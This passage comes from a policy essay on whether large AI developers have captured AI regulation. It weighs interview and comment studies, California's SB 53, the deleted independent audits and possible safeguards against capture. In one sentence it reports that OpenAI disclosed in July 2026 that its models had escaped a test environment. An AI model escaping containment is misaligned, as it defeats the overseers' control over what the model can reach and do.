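| Status | 7 | Politicians who want to be close to famous executives |
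| Media capture | 7 | Sponsored articles and jointly hosted events |
| Donations and gifts | 4 | A venture capital firm's promise to fund like-minded candidates |
| Procedural obstruction | 1 | Delays in bodies that set technical standards |
| Information overload | 1 | Large numbers of comments to a federal agency |

Most of the experts did not think American AI policy was already captured, though many worried about the level of industry influence. A majority feared weak regulation or none at all. Only three discussed companies using regulation to affect competition. One of them said developers were not yet trying to shut out rivals because they had not turned their products into successful businesses. That reason no longer holds in 2026, so the study is weak evidence about what the largest developers want from regulation now.

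The counts measure the number of interviews in which a channel came up, not how much it changed any law. Wei and colleagues did not choose their experts at random and contacted nobody then working for a company that develops general-purpose models. Showing the experts a list may also have prompted some answers. Still, agenda-setting is the hardest channel to detect by comparing bills, because it happens before anyone drafts a clause. One expert said that announcements such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy in effect set the agenda for regulation. Wei and colleagues also note that many companies support regulation in public but much less in private, so a published blueprint may not fully reflect what its author wants.

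According to figures that Wei and colleagues cite, the number of lobbyists working on AI in the United States rose by 120 percent from 2022 to 2023, and industry hired 85 percent of those active in Washington in 2023. In Brussels that year, AI companies accounted for 77 percent of the registered meetings on AI held by senior members of the Commission. Lobbying records show who had the opportunity to influence policy, but rarely which clause they discussed.

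In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) treat governments as partners of the largest AI companies and see a serious threat to the rule of law. Their abstract, carried by the Social Science Research Council, reports 249 instances of capture mechanisms. The most common kinds were efforts to shape public debate and knowledge, and violations or contentious interpretations of laws on matters such as copyright and privacy. The companies' most frequent justification was that regulation stifles innovation. The count does not show how many laws were captured, because Carpenter and Moss's standard would require a researcher to connect each instance to a policy change that harmed the public.

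*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) tested whether companies overwhelm regulators with technical material that nobody else can match, as some scholars fear. The researchers collected 2,664 substantial public comments on 40 federal AI proposals and requests for information, and used language models to extract and help classify the sources each comment cited. In comments of equal length, businesses supplied less evidence than other groups, while universities, governments and civil society supplied significantly more research and legal sources. The study found little support for the idea that public comments alone let industry control what regulators know.

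That result covers only the formal, public channel at federal agencies. A company that can meet officials privately has less need to cite evidence in a public comment. Tran and colleagues also cite earlier work suggesting that businesses have a disproportionate effect on final rules, so businesses can cite less evidence without having less influence.

### The case for capture

Companies influenced what legislators thought the problem was. SB 53 and its two successors deal with catastrophic risk, which developers' safety frameworks had concentrated on since 2023. In its September analysis of SB 53, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote that other harms had already occurred, including deepfakes, bias, privacy violations and lost jobs. It described loss of control and widespread social harm as less established. A critic can fairly ask why the state's main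 law on advanced AI covers disputed dangers but not harms that have already occurred. Even for catastrophic risk, each large developer sets the thresholds at which it considers a model dangerous.

The duties follow what the leading companies already did. One interviewee told Wei and colleagues that large companies may want governments to turn existing practice into law because competitors would have to catch up while they avoided new spending. The cost of writing a framework and employing people to maintain it is also largely fixed. If compliance cost a hypothetical $5 million a year, a developer with $500 million in revenue would spend 1 percent of it, and one with $50 billion would spend 0.01 percent.

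A modest law can also replace a stronger one. Hochul replaced New York's bill with a text based on California's law, and company proposals to Congress would override state laws. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists SB 53's ban on local rules among the changes made to satisfy opponents.

Legislators depend on AI companies for information. According to *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), an industry is easier to capture when technology changes fast, knowledge is unequal and a few firms dominate. Officials who recognise that they lack knowledge ask experts for help, but many AI experts work for companies that are "not disinterested".

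### The case for expertise

AI companies hold much of the information that legislators need about frontier models. Outsiders cannot easily find out how a model behaves before release, which safeguards fail in practice, or how long an internal investigation takes. Wei and colleagues, who wrote their paper to warn about capture, call industry participation essential and say that technical knowledge is particularly important in AI. Tran and colleagues cite a survey of 115 former officials of the US Environmental Protection Agency, in which respondents said they valued comments containing data and technical recommendations.

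Turning a company's promise into law also makes the promise harder to abandon quietly, which matters because the largest developers have weakened some of their voluntary commitments. On this view, existing practice is a sensible starting point because legislators know companies can comply.

The companies' behaviour is also hard to reconcile with a plan to obtain regulation that would benefit them. Google, Meta and OpenAI resisted SB 1047, trade associations opposed SB 53 to the end, and venture capital firms campaigned against New York's bill. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that technology companies have been "remarkably unlikely to lobby for regulatory moats" in recent decades. It adds that AI threatens the interests of teachers, lawyers, health care providers, media companies and others, any of whom might try to capture an AI regulator.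 Excluding developers from the discussion would therefore not remove private interests from it.

Developers also take different positions on regulation. Pielemeier and colleagues found that Google wants established audit firms to check whether a company followed its own process, while Meta's main policy statement does not mention outside audits. Some competitors have objected to the leading companies' calls for regulation. Legislators who hear from rival companies can use one company's knowledge to test another's claims.

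### How the two sides answer each other

The companies' opposition is good evidence against Stigler's version of capture but weak evidence against the corrosive version. A company that expects a bill to pass despite its opposition has good reason to keep fighting it while also asking for lower fines and narrower definitions. California's record fits that description. Its legislators limited some categories of critical safety incident to events that cause actual harm, a change the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection also attributed to concerns raised by opponents.

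Defenders of industry involvement have good arguments for SB 53's focus on catastrophic risk. The law does not prevent California from passing other laws on deepfakes, privacy or employment, and some dangers that looked speculative in 2025 have become more concrete since OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its models had escaped a test environment. But these arguments do not justify letting each developer decide how much catastrophic risk is acceptable. Technical knowledge can help estimate the chance of a disaster, but it does not give those who have it special authority to decide what chance the public should have to accept.

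The evidence on whether weak laws block stronger ones is mixed. New York replaced a ban on unsafe releases with California's text. Illinois legislators started with the same text and added audits, which they might not have had time to do if they had drafted the rest themselves. The difference suggests that a weak law does the most damage when a governor or Congress treats it as the upper limit, as Congress would if it overrode state laws without imposing equally strong duties.

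### Whether SB 53 shuts out small rivals

SB 53 places more duties on large companies than on small ones, which weakens the claim that it protects large companies from smaller competitors. A start-up whose model stays below the computing threshold has none of the law's duties for frontier developers. A start-up that crosses that threshold but stays below the revenue threshold has only the basic duties. It does not have to write a safety framework and is not subject to the law's fines.

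These duties cost little compared with building such a model. One of the three experts who discussed competition with Wei and colleagues said the idea of regulatory barriers to entry "just simply doesn't apply" when training a model costs a billion dollars.

Experience in other industries suggests the worry is justified when small firms bear much of a rule's burden. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) describes how the economist Sam Peltzman revised Stigler's theory to accept that a safety rule can benefit the public and still harm competition. Large drug companies can bear the cost of proving that a medicine is safe and effective far more easily than small innovators can, and many smaller American banks closed after the Dodd-Frank reforms of 2010 raised their costs. SB 53, by contrast, exempts small firms from most of its burden.

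Stigler's article offers a reason for the exemption. He thought small firms have more influence in politics than in the market, so governments tend to favour them when handing out benefits. Under the 1959 oil import quotas, the smallest refineries could import 11.4 percent of their daily needs and the largest only 3.8 percent. California's treatment of small developers fits this part of Stigler's theory better than his prediction about barriers to entry.

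The claim is stronger for a company that has just passed $500 million, because it takes on the full set of duties while competing with firms many times its size. It would also be stronger against a licensing system, or against Anthropic's 2026 proposal to cover any developer that spends over $1 billion a year on AI research, however little it earns. SB 53 has been in force for less than a year, too short a time to tell whether it has discouraged anyone from entering the market.

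### The test applied to California's deleted audits

The removal of independent audits from SB 53 is a good case for Carpenter and Moss's test because it was a clear change and the official papers contain some information about the reason.

The public is plausibly safer if someone independent checks whether developers keep their safety promises. Americans for Responsible Innovation quotes California's expert working group as writing that "transparency alone is insufficient" and that independent verification is necessary. This could be wrong if there are too few competent auditors, because a favourable report might then reassure people without good reason. The audits that Illinois requires have not begun, so there are no results yet.

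**Intent.** Someone in industry probably wanted the audits gone. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection puts the audits first on its list of concessions to opponents, and every opponent it names is a business group. Developers also had a motive to oppose audits, which cost money and can expose violations, though a motive alone would not be enough evidence.

Action is the weakest part of the case because no public record shows a company or association asking for the audits to be removed. One may have asked privately, but legislators might also have dropped the audits to save the state money.

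A duty to describe any use of outside assessors replaced compulsory audits. If the model of the public interest is right, this change moved the text away from the public interest and suited developers.

This evidence makes capture a reasonable suspicion but does not establish it. If a company's letter from August 2025 asking for the deletion were found, it would supply most of the missing evidence. One deletion would still not show that policy moved "consistently or repeatedly" in the industry's favour, although the committee's list of 13 concessions would help support that claim. Even then, the capture would be weak, because the public has more information and legal protection with the law than without it.

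By contrast, the evidence of intent and action is good for the three exclusions from the definition of catastrophic risk, because the trade associations requested them in writing and the matching change followed. But it is hard to show that the public loses much when a law excludes risks to which a model made no material contribution. In California, the change with the best evidence of industry action is not the one most likely to have harmed the public.

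### Safeguards

A legislature could require its members and committees to publish any outside draft text they receive, with the author's name and the date. This would supply the evidence of action that is missing for the audits. Federal agencies already do something similar with public comments, which is why Tran and colleagues could study thousands of them. Anthropic's federal draft offers a small test of what publicity can do, since within days of the leak, critics had identified its weak points and the company had promised to revise it.

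Most of the experts who spoke to Wei and colleagues doubted that transparency rules would be enough. One said that disclosing lobbyists' meetings would help only slightly, though another considered two existing American disclosure laws effective and strictly enforced. A rule requiring the publication of drafts would also miss suggestions that lobbyists make by telephone. An official mention of a comment doesn't prove that the comment had any effect, either. Tran and colleagues cite a study of 854 federal rules in which about two-thirds of the agencies' references to comments came without any change to the binding text.

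Independent technical staff would directly address legislators' dependence on lobbyists. If lobbyists gain influence by doing work that legislators lack the resources to do, publicly paid experts should make that help less valuable. The research on copied model bills supports this indirectly, since legislators with fewer resources relied on such bills more, but it does not show what would happen if a legislature hired AI specialists. It also matters who pays the experts. Industry has funded some technical posts in government, and a former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that extra technical expertise makes congressional offices somewhat less likely to choose the most extreme forms of regulation. Supporters and critics of such posts could disagree about whether that effect reflects better judgment or industry influence.

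People also move between government and industry. One expert in the same study said that reviews of officials' conflicts of interest are less rigorous for AI than for older industries, partly because ethics offices do not know the field. Stricter limits on the jobs officials can take after leaving government would help, but would make it harder to recruit people who understand the technology.

Public money for consumer and civil society groups would let them take part before the main choices are made. A chapter by Daniel Schwarcz in the Tobin Project's *Preventing Regulatory Capture* examines such programmes in insurance regulation, and Wei and colleagues cite his work in suggesting them for AI. The comment study found that civil society groups and universities gave regulators more research than businesses did, which is some reason to expect a benefit. Advocacy groups can also get a bill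 through a legislature when a senator already shares their aims, as happened with SB 53. Neither example proves that public funding would change the outcome of a dispute with a well-funded industry, and wider consultation takes time.

A stricter approach would limit companies' access to officials. The University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight* reports that Birhane and her co-authors looked to campaigns against the tobacco, drug and oil industries, which called for a separation of public and private interests and for binding rules on contact between officials and companies. Binding rules on contact would suit AI well. Full separation would be harder to justify until governments have the staff and legal access to test dangerous models themselves, because so much of the evidence about those models comes from the companies that build them.
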